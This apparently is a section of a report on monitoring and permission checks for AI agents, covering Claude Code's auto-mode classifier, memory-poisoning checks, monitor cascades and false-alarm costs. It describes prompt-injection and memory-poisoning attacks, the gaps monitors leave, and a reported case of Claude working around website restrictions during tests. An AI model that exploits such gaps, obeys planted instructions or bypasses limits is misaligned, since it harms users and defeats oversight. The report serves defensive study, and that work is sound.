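Auto mode, the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses both kinds of check. It replaces the prompts that used to ask users to approve each action, and Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Its input check is the detector that adds warnings to suspicious tool outputs. Its action check is a classifier built on a language model, which judges tool calls before they run, but most calls never reach it. Anthropic exempts three groups:

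| Exempt from the classifier | What the exemption saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches | The cost and delay of a check on very common calls | A file can contain planted text, and only the detector screens it |
| Commands that the user's own narrow rules allow | Repeated checks on commands the user already trusts | A rule may allow more than the user realised |
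| Edits to files inside the project | Delay in routine coding | An edit can do damage itself, or plant code that runs later |

The user's rules would leave a much larger gap if auto mode accepted all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules would let nearly anything run. Auto mode drops the broadest ones, but Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to drop is bound to be incomplete.

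The exemption for edits rests on the assumption that users can review and reverse them. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts for work on servers and software deployment. Each prompt was clear about the user's aim but vague about its target, scope or risk. Of the 253 actions the agent took that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which are exempt from checks. Auto mode missed the largest share of dangerous actions, 92.9%, when the task was to clean up old files. If the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent edited the underlying records directly and got the same result without a check.

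Sending every edit to the classifier might not have helped much. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it examined, compared with 81.0% for the whole system. It also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it examined. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate on real cases, but Ji and colleagues used deliberately ambiguous requests and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. They ran the test in the spring of 2026, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

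The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else, including the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to approve something, and the tool outputs, which could expose it directly to planted instructions. If a web page instructs the agent to send a password file to a stranger, the classifier never receives the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't request this. However, it can't determine where a detail came from. When the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

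In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool outputs to the classifier's input made it worse at catching an agent that oversteps. Showing it only tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

This design makes user messages the classifier's main evidence of permission, so it depends on messages being labeled correctly. *Ajar* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made the agent propose particular tool calls. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they tried. That's reasonable if the user wrote the message. But the previous section described an agent whose software gave group-chat messages the user role. In that agent, a check of this kind would probably have treated a stranger's request as permission.

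Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended badly. When they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same models, the figure fell to 6.9%. Both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models, so these rates may not match what Anthropic's customers get, but the comparison between the two checks is fair. Since August, Anthropic has described a similar remedy. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether the destination is public before the agent uploads code. Trusted software gathers these facts, so the agent can't distort them.

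After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. The system brings in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it also gives a hijacked agent several attempts. Anthropic is stricter when the attempt itself is alarming. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another classifier, which looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it finds an attempt, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

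For the office assistant, reading the calendar would be a sensible exemption from checks. Saving a note to memory is riskier, even though someone could delete the note later. Like the edits inside a project, a saved note can cause harm long after it would have been easy to check.

### Handoffs and teams of agents

Delegating work to another agent creates a new problem for action checks. The helper, or subagent, receives its instructions where a user's request would normally go, so a classifier watching only the subagent would treat whatever the first agent asked for as authorised. Anthropic checks the task before it is handed over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the handoff. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, but only attaches a warning to the results. This preserves the work if the alarm is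 false, but the first agent still reads text that may be hostile.

The pieces of a split-up request can also go to different agents. If an agent gives each of five helpers one harmless-looking piece of a harmful job, a monitor on any single helper will find nothing wrong. Pramod and colleagues suggest watching the agent that gives the orders, because its record contains every piece. The firm can do this for the purchasing department's agent, which it runs itself. If the printing company had its own agent, the firm would see only the messages that agent sends.

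A large team of agents may produce too many intermediate results to monitor. *AgentSoV* borrows a method from manufacturing, where engineers place a few sensors along a production line to find which machine caused a defect. It divides a run into stages, such as finding information, reasoning about it and writing the answer. It uses normal runs to estimate how a disturbance at one stage affects the later ones. Then, given a fixed number of stages to monitor, it picks the set that best distinguishes one source of error from another. It usually leaves out a stage that would reveal the same errors as one already in the set.

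The savings depended on how the team was organised. In Magentic-One, where a lead agent directs specialists such as a web researcher and a programmer, watching 10% of the stages located faults as accurately as watching all of them. In BFCL, a set of tasks that chain tool calls together, watching more stages helped. Some agents mattered much more than others. In Magentic-One, hiding the web researcher's output reduced accuracy the most. In a third set of tasks, hiding either of two agents improved the diagnosis because their output had obscured the signs of a fault.

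These results support watching a few well-chosen stages, but they give only weak support for doing so as a security measure. Even with every stage visible, the method identified the exact faulty step in only 39.3% of failures in Magentic-One and 37.5% in BFCL, so partial coverage could match full coverage without being very accurate. The method also diagnoses ordinary failures after a run ends. An attacker who knew which tenth of the stages the firm watched could target the others.

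### Checking memory when it is written or when it is read

The assistant writes 10,000 notes to memory a day, so checking each note when the assistant writes it would use a third of the firm's 30,000 spare strong checks. If the assistant reads each note 20 times on average, checking every read would take 200,000 checks, and the spare checks would cover only 15% of the reads.

Checking entries when they are stored instead of when they are read also saves computation with fast monitors. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that takes about two milliseconds per entry and runs once, when the entry is stored. A check at reading runs again with every query and takes longer the more entries the agent retrieves.

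A write check may also be more accurate because it can use the conversation that the note came from. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) used the same language model to run two checks on the same harmless conversations. One judged each turn before the agent stored anything from it. The other judged each stored memory whenever the agent retrieved it, without access to the original turn or the question the agent was trying to answer.

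| | Check before storing | Check at each retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per run | 750 | 2,550 |
| Extra tokens | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Harmless items rejected | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The retrieval check could repeat the same mistake. It withheld each rejected memory an average of 2.4 times, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A blind review of 50 rejections found only two justified. Even so, neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, since most of the withheld memories weren't needed. The two checks used different prompts as well as different information, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Bhowmik also tested no attacks, so it's unknown which check would catch more of them.

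Even when emails and web pages are screened for injections, the agent's notes still need a check when it writes them. Dash and colleagues argue that defences against memory poisoning should act at this stage, because injection detectors often miss notes that read like ordinary facts. They recommend strict rules about what an agent may store and a record of where each note came from. With that record, the assistant could give less weight to a note about bank details that came from an outsider's email.

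Some notes still need a second check because they are harmful only in combination. *MemPoison* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of write checks, since each plausible entry is checked before anyone knows what the agent will later retrieve alongside it. Suppose one note says that invoices under $2,000 need no second signature, and another says that the printing company prefers large payments in instalments of $1,900. Either could be true and harmless, but together they let the assistant pay out any amount without a second signature. If the assistant later merges them into a summary, the summary is a new entry and should get its own check. If it only retrieves both during the same task, nothing new is written, so no write check runs.

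Other notes, such as a false account number, become dangerous only in a particular task. The firm could check every note once when it is written, and again only when the assistant uses it for a payment or something equally serious. If 1% of readings led to such a use, the second check would add 2,000 checks a day, for a total of 12,000. It could be part of the check on the payment, as long as the payment check includes the notes the assistant relied on.

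*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a defence that checks memory entries both when they are stored and when the agent retrieves them. The defence gives each new entry a trust score between 0 and 1. At retrieval, it filters and ranks entries by that score and blocks known forms of poisoning, such as an instruction to use one patient's record in place of another's.

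### Limits that leave less to monitor

Before spending the budget, the firm can limit what an attack could achieve. If a task involves only the calendar, the firm can withhold the payment tool, so that an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation can't make the assistant pay anyone. Such limits work even when the attack goes undetected, but they can have substantial drawbacks, as the tool filter in the AgentDojo experiment did.

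The timing of a limit matters as well as its strength. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text. The paper compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys outside text. The real agent counts as secure if injections can't make it leak anything that the imaginary one wouldn't. Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool an injection could use when it first reads outside text. Removing those tools later, even just before the agent reads a secret, leaves time for an injection to leak other private data the agent may already hold.

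The computer-checked proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call. It covers information leaks but not other harmful actions, although removing an agent's payment tool does stop it from paying a thief. The standard also doesn't measure usefulness, so a system that refuses every call would pass. The office assistant has to read the printing company's email before it can pay the invoice, so removing the payment tool at that point would prevent it from finishing the task.

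Asking a person to approve the payment avoids this problem, but the approval has to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, and the system treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the system refuses to send the real reply. If the user approves the exact message, the injected one can't go out in its place. An employee should therefore approve a payment's amount and account number, rather than the assistant's use of the payment tool.

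CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps tool outputs, such as emails, away from the model that writes the plan. A second model reads them and answers the planner's questions, but it can't choose actions. An email that tells the assistant to forward the payroll file would fail, because the model that reads it can't add a step to the plan. The design is weaker against false information. If the plan is to find the account number in an email and pay it, a thief can redirect the payment by supplying a different number, so the payment still needs a check.

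The same division doesn't necessarily make a good monitor. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one role read the untrusted text and another gave the verdict. On split-up requests, it gave the highest suspicion score to about a quarter of harmless traces, apparently because the first role's summary biased the second toward suspicion. As a result, no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit.

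The firm can also close a channel. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026 after its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. This keeps the model from receiving live web pages or acting on them, with no monitor to pay for, but the company can no longer test its models on the live web.

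An office assistant that couldn't read email would be of little use, but its firm could stop it from changing suppliers' bank details. Employees would enter those changes by hand, and the payment tool would reject any account that isn't on the firm's list of supplier accounts. A false account number in an email, a note or a peer message would then be rejected even without a strong check on that channel, so the firm could lower its estimate of the damage from a missed attack in all three.

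## Measuring what each monitor costs and catches

Before dividing its budget, the firm needs to list the cost and delay of a check for each monitor it could use, along with the share of attacks the monitor catches and how often it flags harmless text. These figures change with the length of the task, the monitor's threshold and the kind of attack, so the firm should also record how it measured each one.

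### What a check costs

The cost formula from Pramod and colleagues, given earlier, adds the price of the tokens a monitor reads to the price of the tokens it writes, and multiplies only the second price by the number of samples. Suppose the office assistant's task has 40 messages of 500 tokens each. A monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole history at every message, it reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 410,000. If it rereads the history only at every fourth message, it reads 110,000. The table uses invented prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, with 100 tokens per verdict.

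| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Verdicts | Cost with one sample | Cost with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 20,000 | 40 | $0.04 | $0.12 |
| The whole history at every message | 410,000 | 40 | $0.43 | $0.51 |
| The whole history at every fourth message | 110,000 | 10 | $0.115 | $0.135 |

Averaging five samples triples the cost of the first monitor, because writing makes up half the cost of a single sample, but it adds less than a fifth to the cost of the monitor that rereads everything. The last column assumes that the monitor can write five verdicts after reading the text once. Pramod and colleagues could do this with the models they ran themselves. The two models they rented returned one verdict per request, so a firm using such a model would have to send the text five times to get five verdicts.

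Caching makes rereading cheaper because the provider saves the results of processing a text and charges less when a new request begins with the same text. Rereading at every message adds up to 410,000 tokens, but only 20,000 of those are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the total would cost as much as 59,000 new tokens. Much of a monitor's reading can come from the cache. In one labelling job for the benchmark, a model read 9.4 million tokens from the cache and 1.3 million new ones.

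Step-by-step reasoning raises a monitor's output cost and may not improve its verdicts. Pramod and colleagues tested four monitoring prompts with and without it. With reasoning, Gemma wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens, and its AUC rose by 0.013 to 0.036. Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as many, and its AUC fell slightly with every prompt. At the invented prices, writing 50 times as much would raise the cost of the cheapest monitor from $0.04 to $1.02.

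Delay depends mostly on how many verdicts the agent has to wait for, because repeated samples can run at the same time. At two seconds a verdict, checking every fourth message cuts the delay over 40 messages from 80 seconds to 20. But the harm window in the benchmark's injection attacks was typically only two messages long, so about half of such windows would fall between checks, and the monitor would find the harm only afterwards.

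A broken monitor can use more tokens than a working one. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 used up its output tokens on reasoning before it gave a score. The software recorded each missing score as the lowest possible one, so the AUC was 0.500, the same as guessing. With reasoning turned off, the AUC was 0.967 and the monitor wrote less than a third as many tokens. The researchers suggest counting how many different scores a monitor gives. The broken version gave 10, and the working one gave 303.

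### Comparing monitors at the same false-positive rate

Any monitor can catch every attack by flagging everything, so to compare two detection rates fairly, the firm has to measure both at the same false-positive rate. That rate should produce no more alerts than the firm can handle. AUC isn't enough, because it covers every threshold, including those that would flag half the traffic.

On split-up requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma had almost the same AUC when judging the agent's actions (0.946 and 0.953), but with false positives limited to 10%, Gemma caught 95% of the attacks and Haiku only 55%. Haiku gave each trace a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged 14.5% of harmless traces, which was over the limit, and a threshold of 10 flagged none but missed almost half the attacks. Averaging several scores for each trace would probably have helped by allowing thresholds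 between 9 and 10.

Some monitors give their top score to so many harmless traces that no threshold brings false alarms down to a rate the budget allows. Pramod and colleagues ran three main monitor designs on Gemma against two kinds of attack. Five of the six combinations could keep false alarms within 10%, but only one could keep them within 2%, the share that the original AI control work allowed for human review.

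The firm also has to set each threshold on its own harmless traffic, and a threshold set from a small sample can be inaccurate. On split-up requests, Pramod and colleagues tested thresholds set from only 58 harmless traces. One Qwen3.6 monitor then flagged 1.3% of the other harmless traces instead of the intended 10%, and caught 54% of attacks instead of the 86% possible within that limit. Measuring very low false-positive rates requires much larger samples. If a monitor flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.3%, or 450 false alarms a day at the firm's volume.

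Rates also depend on whether they are measured per message or per task. The benchmark counts a harmless trace as a false alarm if the monitor flags any message in it. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about a third of 40-message tasks if its errors were independent.

### What smaller models miss

The benchmark includes four Qwen3.5 models that differ mainly in size, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In these results, each model judges the agent's current action with the whole conversation available. Detection rates are measured with a false positive rate of up to 10%.

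| Model size | AUC, injections | Detection rate, injections | AUC, split-up requests | Detection rate, split-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.81 | 46.3% | 0.90 | 77.9% |
| 4 billion | 0.92 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.5% |
| 9 billion | 0.96 | 87.8% | 0.95 | 92.6% |
| 27 billion | 0.98 | 99.8% | 0.95 | 94.9% |

With AUC on injections down from 0.98 to 0.81, the smallest model misses more than half the attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. It still catches most split-up requests, so a firm short of money would lose less by using a small model to watch for malicious users than to watch for injections.

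Size is a poor guide to detection when the models come from different families. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, caught 79% of injections, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Specialized training doesn't guarantee good results either. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model trained to classify unsafe text, caught 83% of split-up requests and 49% of injections. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent that obeys an instruction its user never gave. Replacing them with the benchmark's policy list raised its detection of injections only to 52%.

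*AutoMonitor-Bench* compares more models (22) on 3,010 samples of question answering, coding and reasoning. Half the samples contain misbehaviour, and each of these has a harmless counterpart for the same task. False-alarm rates varied about as widely as the miss rates mentioned earlier. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had low miss rates and moderately higher false-alarm rates, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged a large share of harmless answers. Each model answered only yes or no, so the researchers couldn't compare them at a fixed false-alarm rate. Some of the variation may reflect how readily each model answers yes rather than how well it detects misbehaviour.

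The researchers also trained a small Qwen model on examples of insecure code. Training cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But it then missed 86% of coding answers that exploited loopholes in the task. A monitor trained on past attacks may do very well on a test built from the same attacks and badly on new ones. The benchmark doesn't cover planted instructions or poisoned memories, so the firm would have to measure its detection rates for those with other tests.

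### Why most flags are false

Of the office assistant's 150,000 daily messages, 28 are attacks. The assistant's cheap monitor catches 50% of them, or 14. If it also flags 5% of harmless messages, it raises about 7,500 false alarms a day, and only one flag in 537 marks an attack. A person who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,250 hours to review one day's flags.

share of flags that are real = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms)

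A better detection rate would hardly change this share. Even if the cheap monitor caught all 28 attacks, only one flag in 269 would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would help much more. One flag in 55 would then be real, even if the monitor still missed half the attacks.

The share of flags that are real attacks also differs between channels. With the same detection and false-positive rates on every channel, about one flag in 500 is real for tool outputs, compared with one in 1,000 for memory. But a missed attack on memory does two and a half times as much damage, so on average a memory flag is slightly more worth checking.

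The classic source on this problem is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about detecting break-ins from computer records. Axelsson imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Lowering the detection rate matters much less. A detector that caught 70% of intrusions and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events would still have 58% real alarms. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors based on fixed policies could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions.

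Axelsson also expected people to stop paying attention to alarms that were often false. There were no experiments on security staff at the time, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false. Attackers could use this, and Axelsson cites old security advice that the best time to get past an alarm system is during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

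Real security teams have worse ratios than the office assistant. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. But many of the other alerts weren't mistakes. Failed attacks caused 27%, and another 49% correctly matched activity that had a business explanation. The office assistant's flags would probably include similar cases, such as an email with a planted instruction that the assistant would have ignored.

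### People as monitors

The price list should also include human reviewers. If a reviewer costs the firm $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each flag, each review costs $5, fifty times the ten cents assumed for a strong check. The reviewer's detection rate also needs measuring.

In the August 2026 study of permission prompts described earlier, Anthropic found that human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the auto mode classifier caught 89%. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Their detection rate fell as they saw more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

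The overlap matters more to a firm deciding whether to pay for both. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. People added almost nothing in this setting, where they had to find one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A reviewer who reads only what a strong monitor has flagged would see real attacks more often and might stay alert longer, but the study didn't test this.

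It also gives no false-positive rate for the classifier, so the 89% can't be compared with the detection rates in the Qwen table. Ji and colleagues found that an earlier version of the classifier blocked almost a third of safe actions when requests were ambiguous. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were justified.

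The classifier's detection rate also depends on the attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. Its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement came on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which is some evidence that the classifier hadn't simply learned the examples. These results are only weak evidence of how it would handle the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used.

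Some evidence from real use also supports the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people who approve actions manually may do different work from those who use auto mode.

The firm's price list might now look like this:

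| Monitor (invented figures) | Cost per check | Delay | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor | Almost nothing | Under 0.1 seconds | 50% | 5% |
| Strong monitor | $0.10 | 5 seconds | 90% in its original test, 80% on attacks the cheap monitor missed | 1% |
| Human reviewer | $5 | 10 minutes, plus any wait | Not yet measured | Not yet measured |

To fill in the last row, the firm could slip known attacks into the reviewers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did. The firm may run out of reviewer time before it runs out of money. The strong monitor checks about 7,500 flagged messages a day and has capacity for 30,000 more checks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, all 37,500 checks would produce about 375 false alarms, which would take people more than 60 hours a day to review.

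### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm is useful only if the response does more good than harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this with simulated robots. Their monitors predicted when a robot was going to fail its task, and the main response was to stop the robot and start again. To see what else could have happened, the researchers restored saved moments from 1,562 runs and continued them in different ways, 128,340 times in all. They also derived the highest false-positive rate at which acting on alarms is better than ignoring them. In simplified form:

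affordable false-positive rate = (failures ÷ successes) × share of failures caught × (saving per failure caught ÷ cost per false alarm)

One robot failed on 13.7% of its runs. Its monitor caught 88% of the failures, but so late that stopping early saved the equivalent of only 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because the robot abandoned a run that would have succeeded and had to start another. The monitor would therefore break even at a false alarm rate of 1.01%. The researchers had set its threshold for a 5% rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have wasted less. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the start would break even at a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the robot's control model and the timing of the false alarms.

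Ordinary test scores gave little indication of whether the monitors were worth acting on. In tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on several measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 that tested whether acting on their alarms cost less than never intervening. Some detection scores were misleadingly easy to achieve because every failed run ended when time ran out, so counting steps alone separated the failures perfectly from the successes.

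The result depends on how the robot responds to an alarm and how often it fails. Having the robot let go and back away, instead of starting again, cut the net loss from acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but still didn't produce a clear benefit. With a deliberately weakened robot that failed 34% of the time, one monitor produced a net benefit in some tests. A failed run in this simulation wasted only time, and stopping a theft is worth far more than saving that time. The robots' 1% limit therefore doesn't apply to the office assistant, although the formula does.

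Needless interruptions can also hurt the performance of language-model agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, even with the best version of the intervention, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%, while another's was unchanged. The difference came mainly from how well each agent handled interruptions.

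Intervention raises an agent's success rate when its failure rate is above d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of failing tasks that intervention rescues and d is the share of successful tasks that it ruins. In a trial of 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A firm could afford a trial of this size, but the estimate of d is rough because 50 tasks at that failure rate include only five or six successes.

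Acting on alarms can also save tokens overall. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system by Wang and colleagues that restarts agents when they seem likely to fail. The system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. Some of the apparent benefit of a restart can come from having another try, so *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing responses at equal numbers of attempts.

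Suppose the firm using the office assistant blocked every tool output that its cheap monitor flagged. It would stop 10 of the 20 daily attacks and prevent 40 units of harm, but it would also block about 5,000 harmless outputs. If each of these blocks caused 0.02 units of harm through lost work, the total would be 100 units, and the firm would be better off ignoring the flags. Blocking would prevent more harm than it caused only if the false-positive rate were below 2%.

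A warning attached to the text might stop only half of the flagged attacks, preventing 20 units of harm. If each needless warning did 0.001 units of harm, the 5,000 false alarms would do 5 units. The firm could then act on the same monitor's flags, at the same threshold, for a net benefit of 15 units a day.

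## Using cheap monitors to decide when the strong one runs

The office assistant's cheap monitor flags about 7,500 messages a day, of which only 14 are attacks. Blocking every flagged message could do more harm than good, and nobody has time to review them all. The firm can instead run the strong monitor on each flagged message and respond only if that monitor flags it too. Using a cheap monitor to choose what a stronger one reads is called a cascade.

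The cheap monitor scores each message as it arrives. If the score is below the threshold, the message goes straight to the assistant. Otherwise it waits about five seconds for the strong monitor to check it. If the strong monitor also flags it, the firm blocks the message or alerts someone. If not, the message goes through.

### What a cascade costs and catches

Three formulas describe this arrangement:

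cost per message = cheap check + (share of messages flagged × strong check)

detection rate = share of attacks the cheap monitor flags × share of those the strong monitor upholds

false-positive rate = share of harmless messages the cheap monitor flags × share of those the strong monitor upholds

The assistant's cheap checks cost almost nothing, and 5% of its messages go on to a strong monitor that costs ten cents per message. For 150,000 messages a day, the average cost is half a cent per message, or $750 a day. Running the strong monitor on every message would cost $15,000 a day.

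The detection formula uses the strong monitor's detection rate on attacks that the cheap one has already flagged, which can differ from the 90% it caught in its original test. The strong monitor catches 80% of the attacks the cheap one misses. If the cheap monitor would also have flagged half the attacks in the original test, the strong one must have caught all of that half, because 100% and 80% average to 90%. The cascade therefore catches 50% of attacks, not the 45% you would get by multiplying 50% by 90%. Most real strong monitors would also miss a few of the flagged attacks.

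If the strong monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it reads, false alarms fall from about 7,500 a day to about 75. The real number would probably be higher, because a harmless message that triggers one monitor is more likely than average to trigger another.

So the strong monitor removes nearly all the false alarms, but it doesn't catch a single attack that the cheap monitor missed. A perfect strong monitor would do no better, because the other 14 attacks never reach it. The only way to recover them is to have it read messages that the cheap monitor didn't flag, which adds a term to the detection rate:

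extra detection = share of attacks the cheap monitor misses × share of unflagged messages read × strong monitor's detection rate on missed attacks

The firm's 30,000 spare checks would cover about 21% of the unflagged messages. Using them on randomly chosen unflagged messages would raise detection from 50% to about 58%, catching just over two more attacks a day. The strong monitor finds one attack in every 537 flagged messages but only one in about 12,700 unflagged ones, so it makes sense to check the flagged messages first. Once it has read all of those, it can only find more attacks among the unflagged messages.

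*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that reviewing only flagged items can miss real attacks. The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI agents. An automated stage labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 were real attacks in the discussions the researchers studied. Human reviewers found 11 more among items that the same stage had kept under another label, so reading only the labelled attacks would have missed about a quarter of the 43 confirmed. The reviewers could not have found any attacks that earlier filters had discarded.

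### Where auto mode loses attacks

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of the action check in Claude Code's auto mode. The same model runs both stages. It first gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same prompt again with a new final instruction to reason carefully. Almost all of the second prompt is cached, so most of the extra compute goes to writing out the reasoning.

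The last column of this table comes from dividing the rate for both stages by the rate for the quick verdict alone:

| Test set | Flagged by the quick verdict | Blocked after both stages | Share of flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 93.4% | 83% | 89% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 98.2% | 94.3% | 96% |

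Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls, the quick verdict would flag 850, and reasoning would cut that to 40. Reasoning would also remove about one in nine of the quick verdict's correct flags.

The reasoning stage misses more dangerous actions than the quick verdict does. The quick verdict misses 6.6% of the real cases and the reasoning stage wrongly clears another 10.4%, so the whole system misses 17%. Even perfect reviews of everything the quick verdict passes could recover only the 6.6%, so Anthropic has more to gain from improving the reasoning stage. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission. In the office assistant, by contrast, all the misses come from the cheap monitor.

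The 17% is about nine misses in only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The estimate that 89% of real flags survive reasoning depends on just five or six cases that were flagged and then cleared. The much larger synthetic set gives 96%, but its attempts may be easier to recognise. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier but hasn't published new figures for each stage.

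When some actions are exempt from the check, the formula needs another factor, the share of dangerous actions that the classifier examines. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier caught 29.7% of the dangerous actions it examined, while the whole system caught 19% of all dangerous actions. Dividing 19 by 29.7 puts the share examined at about 64%, so even a perfect classifier would have missed the other 36%.

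### What the savings are measured against

A cascade can look very cheap next to an expensive alternative. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe four systems that Anthropic built to protect its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The systems look for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers tried to defeat each one:

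| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one and passes about 10% of traffic to it. By the cost formula, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so making the larger one cheaper would save little. The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passes on only 5.5% of traffic.

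The paper's headline 40-fold saving is measured against the second system, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the first system, the saving is about 29-fold. Part of the 40-fold saving comes from updating the larger classifier and the software around it, which cut costs threefold. That leaves about a 14-fold saving for the probe and the cascade together.

Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the last system and two in 226,000 on the second, a difference too small to show that the last system is safer. But the results give no sign that it is weaker, even though it uses much less compute, and that is good evidence for the design.

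*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It also starts with a probe, which clears prompts that score below one threshold and flags those above a higher one. Only the prompts in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts in that range, the cascade had a lower error score than either monitor alone.

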